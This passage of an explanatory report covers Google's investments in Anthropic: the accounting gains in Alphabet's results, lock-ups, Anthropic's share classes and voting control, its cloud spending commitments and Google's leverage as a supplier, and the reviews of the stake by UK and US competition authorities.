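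Alphabet uses valuation models to adjust for differences in rights between old and new shares, so the old shares aren't necessarily valued at the full price of new ones. This is another reason the May figure above is approximate.

Holders generally account for convertible notes as debt. They estimate the notes' value every quarter, but usually don't count a rise as profit until they sell or convert the notes. Amazon, for example, recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, helped by the conversion of some notes. At the end of that quarter, its Anthropic investment consisted of $42.2 billion in notes and $32 billion in preferred stock, according to Nolan.

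Anthropic issued the notes, so it records the same rise in their value as a cost, which made up most of its loss in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company's cash flow over the same months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

These rules also suggest that Google's own $750 million note had probably become shares by the end of June, unless its conversion price was much higher than those in Amazon's notes. At Amazon's conversion prices, the note would have been worth between $8 billion and $20 billion after the May round. But apart from the shares already discussed, Alphabet had only $7.2 billion of private investments on its books at the end of June.

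Now that Anthropic is listed, Alphabet has to value the shares at the market price at the end of every quarter, starting on 31 December 2026, and include the whole change in its profit. If the price is still $88.91 on that date, Alphabet will record a gain of about $53 billion before tax, assuming it last valued the shares at the May price. If the price has fallen to $57, it will record a loss of about $3 billion, all on the stock it bought at the listing.

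When Alphabet has "significant influence" over a company but not control, it records a share of the company's profits and losses instead of following the share price. Under that method, Anthropic's large paper loss would have reduced Alphabet's profit in the first half of 2026.

### What the gains did to Alphabet's profit

Alphabet publishes one total for the gains and losses on its shareholdings, with a separate line for private companies. The next table compares both figures with Alphabet's net income, or profit after tax. It leaves out the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic closed no funding round.

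| Quarter | Gain on all shareholdings, before tax | From private companies | Net income | Part of net income that came from the gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | $9.8 billion | $9.3 billion | $34.5 billion | About 22% |
| April to June 2025 | $1.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $28.2 billion | About 4% |
| July to September 2025 | $10.7 billion | Most of it | $35.0 billion | About 24% |
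| January to March 2026 | $36.9 billion | $36.2 billion | $62.6 billion | About 46% |
| April to June 2026 | $99.0 billion | $77.4 billion | $112.1 billion | 69% |
| July to September 2026 | Loss of $8.7 billion | Unclear | $26.5 billion | None: the loss cut it by a fifth |

The last column allows for tax. Fortune (2026) reports that the $99.0 billion gain in the second quarter of 2026 added $77.1 billion to net income, which implies tax of about 22%, and the estimates for the other quarters use the same rate. That $77.1 billion is the after-tax gain on all shareholdings, not to be confused with the $77.4 billion in the table, which is the pre-tax gain on private companies.

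In early 2025, at most about $5.6 billion of this came from Anthropic, because Google's stake was worth no more than $8.6 billion and had cost at least $3 billion. Alphabet (2025) attributed its other income in the third quarter of that year mainly to unnamed private holdings. Anthropic was very likely one of them, because its valuation had nearly tripled in a September round.

In *Google's business did great*, Molla credits private companies "like Anthropic and SpaceX" for the gain in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's share price nearly doubled in the February round, which would have added about $13 billion to the value of the shares Google then held, or roughly a third of the quarter's gain.

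Fortune wrote on 22 July that most of the money in Alphabet's record second quarter came from Anthropic and SpaceX, in unclear proportions, but another Fortune (2026) article, published the next day, attributed it mostly to SpaceX. The share estimates suggest a split closer to even. About 1.48 billion Anthropic shares rising from $25 to $57 would have produced $47 billion, just under half of the $99.0 billion. After tax, that would be about a third of Alphabet's profit for the quarter.

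In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, but its net income fell 24%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the fall largely to a swing from investment gains to losses. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) puts the cost to net income at $6.7 billion.

SpaceX is a more likely cause of the loss than Anthropic, which was still private and held no funding round in those months. Alphabet owned $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock at the end of June, so a fall of 9% would explain the whole loss. By 23 July the shares had dropped to $118.24, below their offer price of $135, according to a briefing published with The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. The value of Alphabet's Anthropic shares could now swing from quarter to quarter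 in the same way.

### A very large return, on paper

Google's overall return hides big differences between its payments. The table values each at the offer price of $83, again using estimated share numbers.

| Payments | Amount | Approximate shares | Value at $83 | Value for each dollar paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to 2025 | $3.3 billion to $4.15 billion | 1.08 billion | $89 billion | $21 to $27 |
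| Spring 2026 | $10 billion | 400 million | $33 billion | $3.30 |
| May 2026 | $10 billion | 175 million | $15 billion | $1.50 |
| Listing | $10 billion | 120 million | $10 billion | $1 |

About a tenth of the money produced 60% of the value. The early investments were very successful, and even the April commitment had made Google a good profit by the time of the listing.

Google's purchases in the rounds that set the price don't explain much of its gains, although such purchases are a fair worry about private valuations in general. Investors other than the cloud companies supplied most of the May round at the same price, and the public later paid considerably more.

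Alphabet has turned hardly any of its investment gains into cash, which is a better reason for caution. It recorded $135.9 billion of gains on shareholdings in the first half of 2026, but the shares it sold in those months had gained only $992 million since it bought them. Over the same six months, Alphabet raised about $106 billion by issuing stock and debt and spent $22.1 billion on securities of private companies. Selling the Anthropic stake at the offer price would also incur roughly $25 billion in tax, assuming a 22% rate on a gain of about $113 billion.

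Google has paid an average of about $19 a share, so the price would have to fall nearly 80% from its 20 November level before Google lost money overall. But Alphabet could report large losses after a much smaller fall, because each quarter's gain or loss is measured from the price at the end of the previous quarter.

### When can Google sell?

Google probably can't sell any of its shares yet. Before a listing, existing holders normally sign lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling for a set period. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's lock-ups and similar restrictions cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares Anthropic could still issue for options, employee awards and convertible notes.

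The restrictions end in stages. Up to 315 million shares were free on the first day of trading, but they belonged to current and former staff and to directors and officers other than the founders. Class N stock, the kind Google owns, first appears in the release on 15 December 2026:

- up to 303 million Class A and Class N shares on 15 December
- another 303 million on 5 January 2027
- 353 million on 19 January and 353 million on 2 February
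- about 1.7 billion shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026

Further releases follow Anthropic's earnings reports over the next year, until every share is free.

It is unclear how many of the shares in each release are Google's. If every holder could sell the same proportion, Google would be able to sell about 35 million shares on 15 December, worth about $3 billion at the 20 November price, and about 150 million by early February. That would still be only 8% of its holding. Google may have agreed to wait longer, as some large investors do. At the end of June all of Alphabet's SpaceX stock was under restrictions, with $14.1 billion of it locked up through the third quarter of 2027. (Alphabet still recorded those shares at the quoted market price.)

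The 120 million shares from the private placement may have a separate resale limit. US securities law normally requires buyers to hold such stock for at least six months before reselling it to the public, unless the company registers the shares sooner.

Even after the restrictions end, Google would probably get much less than the quoted value if it sold its whole stake quickly. It owns about twice as many Anthropic shares as the 857 million that investors traded on the first day, which was unusually busy. Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the MarketWatch article, expects the newly released shares to put downward pressure on the price if their holders sell, and Google's sales would add to that supply.

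## Does the stake give Google influence over Anthropic?

The shares alone give Google very little influence. They carry no ordinary vote, and Anthropic's founders and an independent trust together choose all seven directors. Google has much more leverage as a supplier, because Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with it by July 2033 and makes some of its sales through Google's cloud. Google would have most of that leverage even if it owned no shares. No public evidence shows that Google has used its position to force a decision on Anthropic.

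### Who controls the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Only Class A and Class N give holders a claim on the company's profits, and the other three exist to divide control of the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
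| N | Google, Amazon, other business partners and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

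The general vote decides most questions that go to stockholders, including who fills the three board seats the trust does not fill. The founders can choose those three directors even if every public shareholder objects.

Google owns slightly more of Anthropic than the company's seven founders do combined. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold about 1.7 billion, against Google's 1.77 billion. But the founders' voting majority comes from the Class F share, which will still carry 50.1% of the vote after they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, and however much new stock Anthropic issues. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies.

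The founders could lose the voting power of the Class F share in two ways. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share also disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Either event would give more power to Class A holders and none to Google.

The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a board committee, so no shareholder has a say in the choice. Because the trust alone can elect most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under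 Nasdaq's rules, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. It may therefore ignore some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees support them. The employees' Class E stock doesn't give Google influence, because employees lose it if they go to work for a rival, and Google would presumably count as one.

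Google does have a vote where the law requires one. Delaware law generally gives every class of stock, even a non-voting one, a vote on any charter change that would worsen that class's rights. Google and Amazon together hold about 3.7 billion Class N shares, probably a majority of the class, so together they could probably block such a change. This protects their investment but doesn't help them choose a director or set company policy.

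### What happens to the votes if Google sells

Google's Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so Google can't gain votes by moving the shares to another part of Alphabet.

Suppose one buyer took Google's whole holding. Subtracting the known Class N holdings from Anthropic's 13.35 billion issued shares leaves at most about 8.6 billion in Class A. Adding Google's 1.77 billion would give the buyer roughly 17% of the Class A votes:

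1.77 / (8.6 + 1.77) = 17%

Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer, with 17% of Class A, would have about 8.5% of the general vote. The founders could still outvote everyone else combined. If they were deadlocked, though, their votes would be divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote, and the buyer's stake would count for 17% of the general vote.

A sale would therefore reduce the voting power of the other Class A holders without affecting the founders' majority. The conversion rule is much less of a threat to Anthropic's independence than it would be if every share had one vote.

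### Rights in the contracts

A shareholder without votes can still have power through a contract, such as the right to approve certain decisions, see internal information, or match a rival's offer before the company accepts it (a right of first refusal). According to the court filings of early 2025, Google had no board seat and could not send an observer to board meetings.

It is unclear whether Google now has any consent, information or first-refusal rights. Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement with its prospectus. Such agreements usually give large investors regular financial reports and a chance to join new funding rounds, but these rights usually end when the company goes public. Even if Google had information rights, they would matter less now because Anthropic has to publish its results every quarter. A right of first refusal over a sale of the whole company would be more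 serious because it could discourage other bidders, although nobody can buy Anthropic against the founders' wishes.

Google's financing agreement gives it one clear source of pressure on Anthropic, the right to defer money tied to the revenue targets. In March 2026, with $30 billion still to come, a threat to delay would have been serious. It is much weaker today because Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then kept about $117 billion from the listing. Google's last $10 billion equals about 4% of that combined total.

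### How much Anthropic buys from Google

Anthropic has used Google's cloud since at least early 2023, but the contracts became far larger from October 2025. In that month Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that was to provide more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. (Data centres are measured by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

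The April 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom (which helps Google make its TPUs) added several gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027. Another agreement that month added five gigawatts over five years, alongside the $40 billion commitment. These announcements may overlap, so adding up the gigawatts could count some capacity twice.

The spending commitments are a better measure of dependence. The table uses the minimums and yearly averages in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

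| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end either agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

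Google's contract with Anthropic, signed in March 2026 and amended through October, is still growing. Its minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the first public filing on 26 October to $121.3 billion a week later, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The table leaves out much of what Anthropic will spend on Google's chips. Anthropic has also committed to buy TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Some of that money will go to suppliers other than Google. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) also reports an equipment lease with about $125.2 billion of rent over five years. This is probably the Broadcom lease, and the equipment is probably TPUs.

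If so, and if none of the three deals overlap, Anthropic has committed to spend between $371 billion and $397 billion with Google or on its chips. That would be roughly 36% to 44% of Anthropic's total computing commitments, depending on whether the published total of $895.4 billion includes the 2028 to 2031 capacity. Google's own contract is only 14% of the $895.4 billion, so Anthropic seems to depend much more on Google's chip designs than on its cloud.

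The relationship is also lopsided, because ending the contract would be an emergency for Anthropic but not for Google. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that $16.5 billion a year is about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. It is about 24% of Anthropic's revenue, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

### Where a supplier has leverage

Google's contract obliges it to deliver the capacity Anthropic has paid for, so it can't simply cut Anthropic off, even though the two compete. Google has more room to bargain over capacity Anthropic hasn't yet bought.

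Anthropic has often needed more computing power. Customer demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products surprised it in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Franzen reports that Anthropic has said cloud providers sometimes would not sell it as much computing power as it wanted. Google needs the same chips to train and run Gemini, so it must repeatedly decide how many to keep and how many to sell to a rival.

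A shortage of computing power can be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term ones. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for donations also contributed to the loss. A supplier that can offer cheaper capacity during a shortage can ask for a lot in return, whether or not it owns shares.

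Anthropic would be in a still weaker position if its sales fell. Customers paying by usage supplied 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of them have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic's own contracts run for years, so it would still owe Google the minimum if customers left. Franzen notes that missing certain payments could also put it in default under other agreements. Anthropic might then have to ask Google for easier terms, and Google could demand something in exchange. This seems the most likely way for Google to gain real influence over Anthropic's decisions.

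### Selling Claude through Google

Google is also one of Anthropic's distributors. Business customers can buy Claude through the large cloud companies' marketplaces, often on the same bill as their other cloud services. EconoTimes reports that sales through these marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The share for the first nine months of 2026 was 44%, which implies about 40% in the third quarter.

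These percentages cover all providers together, including Amazon and Microsoft. Google's part is not public and could be small. But the percentages do show that Anthropic relies heavily on companies that also compete with it, a conflict Anthropic warns investors about in its prospectus.

As a marketplace owner, Google could promote its own models over Claude or ask for a higher fee when the contract comes up for renewal. It would have to do this carefully, because customers can also get Claude directly from Anthropic or on other clouds, and those who leave may take other cloud spending with them. If the recent fall in the marketplaces' share continues, Google will also have less leverage.

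### Does Google's money just come back to Google?

Some critics describe arrangements like this as circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money that the customer uses to buy the supplier's products. A simplified version with $10 billion works like this:

1. Google pays Anthropic $10 billion for new shares.
2. Anthropic pays Google $10 billion for computing power.
3. Google reports $10 billion of cloud revenue and still owns the shares.

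Google has its cash back, minus the cost of providing the computing. Its revenue is $10 billion higher, although no money has come from outside the two companies. If investors value Anthropic more highly because its capacity is growing, Alphabet can also report a gain on its Anthropic shares.

Sales of this kind may not reflect real demand. In that case, they would stop if Google stopped investing, and Alphabet would lose cloud revenue at the same time as its Anthropic shares lost value. *Google’s 14% Anthropic Stake and $1.25B Monthly Compute Deal*, a brief market summary, raises the same concern about SpaceX, which Google partly owns and which also sells computing power to Anthropic.

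The actual sums between Google and Anthropic are less symmetrical than in the example.

| Payment | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google to Anthropic, for shares and notes | $33 billion to $34 billion | 2023 to November 2026 |
| Google to Anthropic, still conditional | Up to $10 billion | By December 2030 |
| Anthropic to Google, minimum spending | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
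| Anthropic to Google and other suppliers, more TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 |
| Customers to Anthropic | $33.2 billion | January to September 2026 |

If Anthropic spent the whole $40 billion of Google's April commitment on its cloud contract with Google, that would cover a third of the contract's minimum. The other $81 billion would have to come from customers or other investors. The $30 billion that Google has paid so far under the commitment would last less than two years at the contract's average rate.

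The accusation fits 2026 better than the whole contract. At the average rate, Anthropic would pay Google about $12 billion between April and December, much less than the $30 billion it received, so Google has probably put more money into Anthropic this year than it has got back.

### Revenue and cash reserves

The best reply to the charge is that Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. By Mowshowitz's count in October, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, so in its whole existence it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned. If most of the investors' money is still in the bank, Google's investments can't have paid for much of Anthropic's computing.

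Before Anthropic published its accounts, it was not obvious how much of its capital was unspent. PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment. That figure was the amount Anthropic had raised, and most of it was apparently unspent.

Anthropic also has enough revenue to pay its current computing bills. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion and it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 58% of revenue. Its minimum payments to Google average $4.1 billion a quarter. Google had supplied only about $23 billion of the money Anthropic had raised by then, so without Google's investment Anthropic would still have had well over $100 billion at the end of September.

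The price of the shares is further evidence. A supplier that wanted to secretly subsidise a customer could overpay for its stock and recover the excess through sales. Google instead bought shares in the spring of 2026 at a price that other investors were soon willing to double, and at the listing it paid the same $83 as the public.

These replies have limits. Anthropic's operating cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026 partly because of when customers paid and when its own bills came due, so the cash figures may make its finances look somewhat stronger than they are. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use or products, so some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its suppliers too, though it is unclear how much.

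Google is one of several suppliers that have also backed Anthropic financially. Amazon has invested $18 billion, Microsoft and Nvidia promised up to $15 billion in 2025, and the six other buyers in the private placement paid $16 billion. Most of these companies sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Together with Google's money, the total is up to about $83 billion, or roughly a third of all the money Anthropic has raised, including at the listing.

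Anthropic's future bills are a bigger concern than its past ones. It has $70.7 billion due in the year from the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Unless revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic will have to pay for part of its computing with investors' money. It has enough cash to do this for a year or two. If growth stopped for longer, Anthropic would be using investors' money to pay suppliers who are also its investors, and the charge of circular financing would be largely right.

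For now, the evidence supports a weaker version of the charge, that Google's investment helps Anthropic sign very large contracts earlier than it otherwise could and that Google benefits from those contracts. But customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has used so far.

### Could Anthropic do without Google?

Anthropic uses graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Google's TPUs, EconoTimes reports. It can use the competition among these suppliers as leverage when it negotiates new contracts, and no single supplier can shut it down entirely.

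Anthropic couldn't replace Google quickly, however. Engineers have to adapt and test AI software before it runs efficiently on a different type of chip. The other suppliers may also have little capacity to spare, and Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum payments. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic against unreasonable demands over new capacity, but much less against the sudden loss of capacity it already uses.

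Anthropic's dealings with SpaceX show that this kind of power depends little on owning shares. Zinner reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI division, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX bought no shares in the private placement, yet it will be able to withdraw a large amount of computing power at short notice, which Google can't do under its own contract.

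### Has Google used its leverage?

Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any of them has pressured Anthropic. Anthropic's known decisions don't look like those of a company under Google's control. Anthropic promised much of its training work to Amazon in 2023, while Google was a shareholder, and has since signed large contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX. It still competes directly with Gemini for business customers.

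In 2026, Google got a low share price and an ownership cap that can be waived. Amazon got similar terms, so Google's terms are poor evidence that it has any special influence over Anthropic.

Some kinds of influence would be hard to see from outside. Anthropic's managers might avoid a decision that would annoy Google without Google asking them to. Google also learns useful things about Anthropic by doing business with it, such as how much computing power it orders and how much Claude Google's cloud customers buy. Any supplier that is also a rival could have this kind of influence and information, even without a stake.

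The stake probably makes Google a somewhat friendlier supplier, since damage to Anthropic would reduce the value of a holding worth about $157 billion in late November. But Google still has reason to compete with Anthropic. If Gemini takes a dollar of profit from Claude, Google gains the dollar and loses only about 13 cents through its share of Anthropic.

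## What have competition authorities done about the stake?

British and American authorities examined Google's stake in Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 and left it in place. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it had no power to review the partnership. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of it without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell the stake, then dropped the request less than four months later. All of this happened before Google invested another $30 billion in 2026, and it is unclear whether any authority has reviewed that investment.

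### The UK review

The CMA asked for comments on the partnership in July 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 24 October and closed it on 19 November, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). It had to decide whether the partnership counted as a merger. Under UK law, a deal can count as a merger even if a company doesn't buy a majority stake or any voting rights, as long as it gains some form of control over the other company. The lowest form is material influence, the ability to affect the other company's strategic direction and how it sets and pursues its commercial goals.

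The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) examines the ways Google might have gained material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, its loans could convert only into more non-voting shares, and it had no right to a board seat. A side letter did entitle Google to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests could differ from Google's. The CMA therefore thought it unlikely that Google could exert material influence through consultation alone.

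The CMA also looked at Google as a supplier. It accepted that a company can gain material influence by providing computing power, distribution or money that another company can't do without. But in 2023, Anthropic's main cloud provider was Amazon. Anthropic also sold Claude directly and through Amazon's cloud, and it kept raising money from other investors. Nothing in the computing, distribution or funding agreements let Google influence Anthropic's policy, for example by requiring Google's consent to a decision.

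The CMA's best evidence came from internal documents, which showed a lot of contact between the two companies, most of it technical, and no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, so it could not take the case further.

The partnership also failed a size test, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million. The CMA could have used a different test based on the companies' share of supply in the UK, but it did not need to decide whether the partnership met it. Anthropic welcomed the outcome and told Mobile World Live that its investors did not diminish its independence.

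The decision also shows that Google and Anthropic signed the first version of the side letter in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, so the collapse probably did not prompt Google's first deal. The CMA recorded "a series of convertible notes", which suggests that the $750 million note was not the only one. Some of the $2 billion that Google committed in 2023 may have been loans. The CMA blacked out Google's fully diluted percentage for August 2024 and at least two of Google's rights under the side letter.

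### The FTC's study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of an offence. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which compares the sums that the companies or the press had already made public.

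| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending promised in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had promised to invest. The staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that cloud companies might use it to limit their losses. At least one cloud company had said publicly that it made its investment and cloud deals separately, but the internal documents suggested that more than one saw a link. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that if its AI partner could not pay, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

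Google's $2.55 billion is the $2 billion from October 2023 plus $550 million from earlier that year, a figure the FTC took from the *Wall Street Journal*. Most other reports give $300 million for the earlier investment. Google may have bought more shares in the spring of 2023. If the *Journal* was right, Google's total for 2023 to 2025 was between $3.55 billion and $4.3 billion, slightly more than the total from the usual figures.

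The staff found that the cloud companies had rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees". At least one cloud company could see its partner's revenue trends every week. At least one partnership effectively stopped the AI developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud. The staff removed names to protect confidential information, so readers usually cannot tell which findings apply to Google. The CMA's decision is a better source on Google's consultation rights.

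The last part of the study listed risks to watch. Other AI developers might find it harder to get chips and engineers, the partners might find it harder to change suppliers, and the cloud companies might use what they learned to build competing products. Two of the FTC's commissioners objected to this part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called it speculation that a quick study of three partnerships could not support, and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He supported publishing the rest and wrote that the FTC should make sure large technology companies do not control AI developers to blunt competition. Ferguson became the FTC's chair a few days later.

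### The attempt to force a sale

A case about internet search threatened Google's stake much more seriously. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it their default search engine. On 20 November, the day after the CMA closed its inquiry, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies. One would have barred Google from owning, investing in or collaborating with companies that control where people search for information, including makers of AI products that answer queries. Bloomberg's *US Justice Department Seeks to Unwind Google’s Anthropic Deal* (2024) reported that this remedy was meant to cover Anthropic, according to people familiar with the department's thinking.

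The government argued that AI companies might compete with Google's search engine, and that owning stakes in them would help Google protect its monopoly. Google replied that the plan would "chill" its investment in AI. The ban on collaboration might have hurt Anthropic more than the sale of the shares would have, because Anthropic could have lost access to Google's chips and cloud services.

Anthropic asked in February 2025 to take part in the hearing on remedies. It told the court that the proposal had "blindsided" it, MLex reports, and that Google's AI investments had never been part of the case. It said the restrictions would hurt its fundraising and give an "unjustified windfall" to larger competitors such as OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini. According to MediaPost, the government answered that Anthropic had known since October that a split from Google was possible.

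On 7 March, the government nevertheless dropped its proposal to force the sale. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that evidence gathered for the hearing pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) instead presents the change as part of the new Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI. Both explanations may be true. The department still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, so it had not become lenient towards Google in general.

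Instead of the sale, the government asked that Google be required to report any new interest in a company with a generative AI product at least 30 days before completing the deal. If the government requested more information, Google would have to wait another 30 days after supplying it. The department explained that it was still worried about Google's "potential to use its sizable capital to exercise influence in AI companies".

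The government then argued that Anthropic no longer had a reason to take part in the case, according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025). On 3 April, Mehta denied Anthropic's request to intervene. MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025) quotes his reasoning: neither company had indicated that Google wanted to invest in Anthropic again, so the harm Anthropic feared might never happen. About a year later, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company.

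Anthropic could still file a friend-of-the-court brief, and did in May with two technology industry groups. Godoy reports for Reuters that Anthropic opposed even the notice rule, arguing that it would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies. This seems exaggerated, at least for Anthropic, because a month's delay matters little to an investor planning to put in billions. It could matter to a small company running out of cash.

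### The court's ruling and the appeal

Mehta rejected the notice rule on 2 September 2025 in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He reasoned that a remedy has to fit the offence, and that a court cannot use one violation to police unrelated ones a company might commit later. Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts, and he had not found any illegal acquisition or joint venture. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome.

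In the ruling, Mehta named Claude among the chatbots that people now use to find information they once got from search engines. He barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app and from forbidding its partners to offer other companies' AI products. This protects Claude's access to phones and browsers but does not affect Google's shares in Anthropic.

The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025, and the case is now under appeal. In a May 2026 brief, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists both the September ruling and the final judgment among the decisions under review. It is unclear whether anyone has asked the appeals court to restore the notice rule. The court is very unlikely to revive the proposal for a forced sale, because the government withdrew that request before the hearing.

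### Did the 2026 purchases need approval?

Google probably did not have to notify the US authorities of its 2026 purchases, because its shares don't let it help elect Anthropic's directors. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions and wait before completing them, so that the government can look for competition problems first. Each of Google's three purchases was about 80 times the 2025 minimum size of $126.4 million, but the act generally applies only to assets and voting securities.

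These filings are normally confidential, so Google could have made one without the public knowing. It has completed all three purchases, so any waiting period must be over.

The government's draft of the rule that Mehta rejected covered any interest in an AI company, "including a financial, security, loan, equity, or management interest", unless Google already had to report the deal under the act. It would therefore have applied to non-voting shares and convertible notes of any size, although Mehta described it as a way to catch deals too small for the existing law. If he had accepted the rule, Google would very probably have had to report the April 2026 commitment before buying the first shares under that commitment.

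The government can challenge the purchases even without a filing. The Clayton Act prohibits buying any amount of another company's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, and the government can sue after a deal has closed. The act makes an exception for investors who do not use their stock to reduce competition, and Google's lack of votes would help it claim that exception. It is unclear whether any authority or legislator has formally objected to the 2026 purchases.

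In the UK, companies do not have to notify mergers, but the CMA can open a case itself. Under its guidance, it may examine any shareholding of 15% or more for material influence, and smaller ones only in exceptional cases. This could explain why Google's ownership caps were 15% and then 14.99%, although neither company has said so. The caps did not prevent the 2024 review, because the CMA considers the whole relationship.

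In a new UK review, Anthropic would now almost certainly pass the turnover test. Even if only 1% of its revenue came from the UK, its UK turnover for the first nine months of 2026 would be $332 million, far above the old £70 million threshold and the £100 million one that replaced it in 2025. Google is also a more important supplier than it was, and its minimum contract is now larger than Amazon's.

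On the other hand, Google still has no ordinary vote, and Anthropic has far too much cash to depend on Google's money. The CMA would probably reach the same conclusion, but the question of supply would be harder than in 2024. The CMA normally has four months after a deal is completed and made public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, so the deadline for the November purchase is about 20 March 2027.

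### Do the legal tests miss Google's leverage?

Critics call partnerships like this one "quasi-mergers". According to PYMNTS, regulators worry that large technology companies can gain substantial influence over smaller ones through money, board seats or shared resources without formally acquiring them.

This criticism fits the American filing rule well. Google could put $30 billion into a direct competitor that also depends on Google's chips and probably not have to report it, even though buying a small block of voting shares may require a report.

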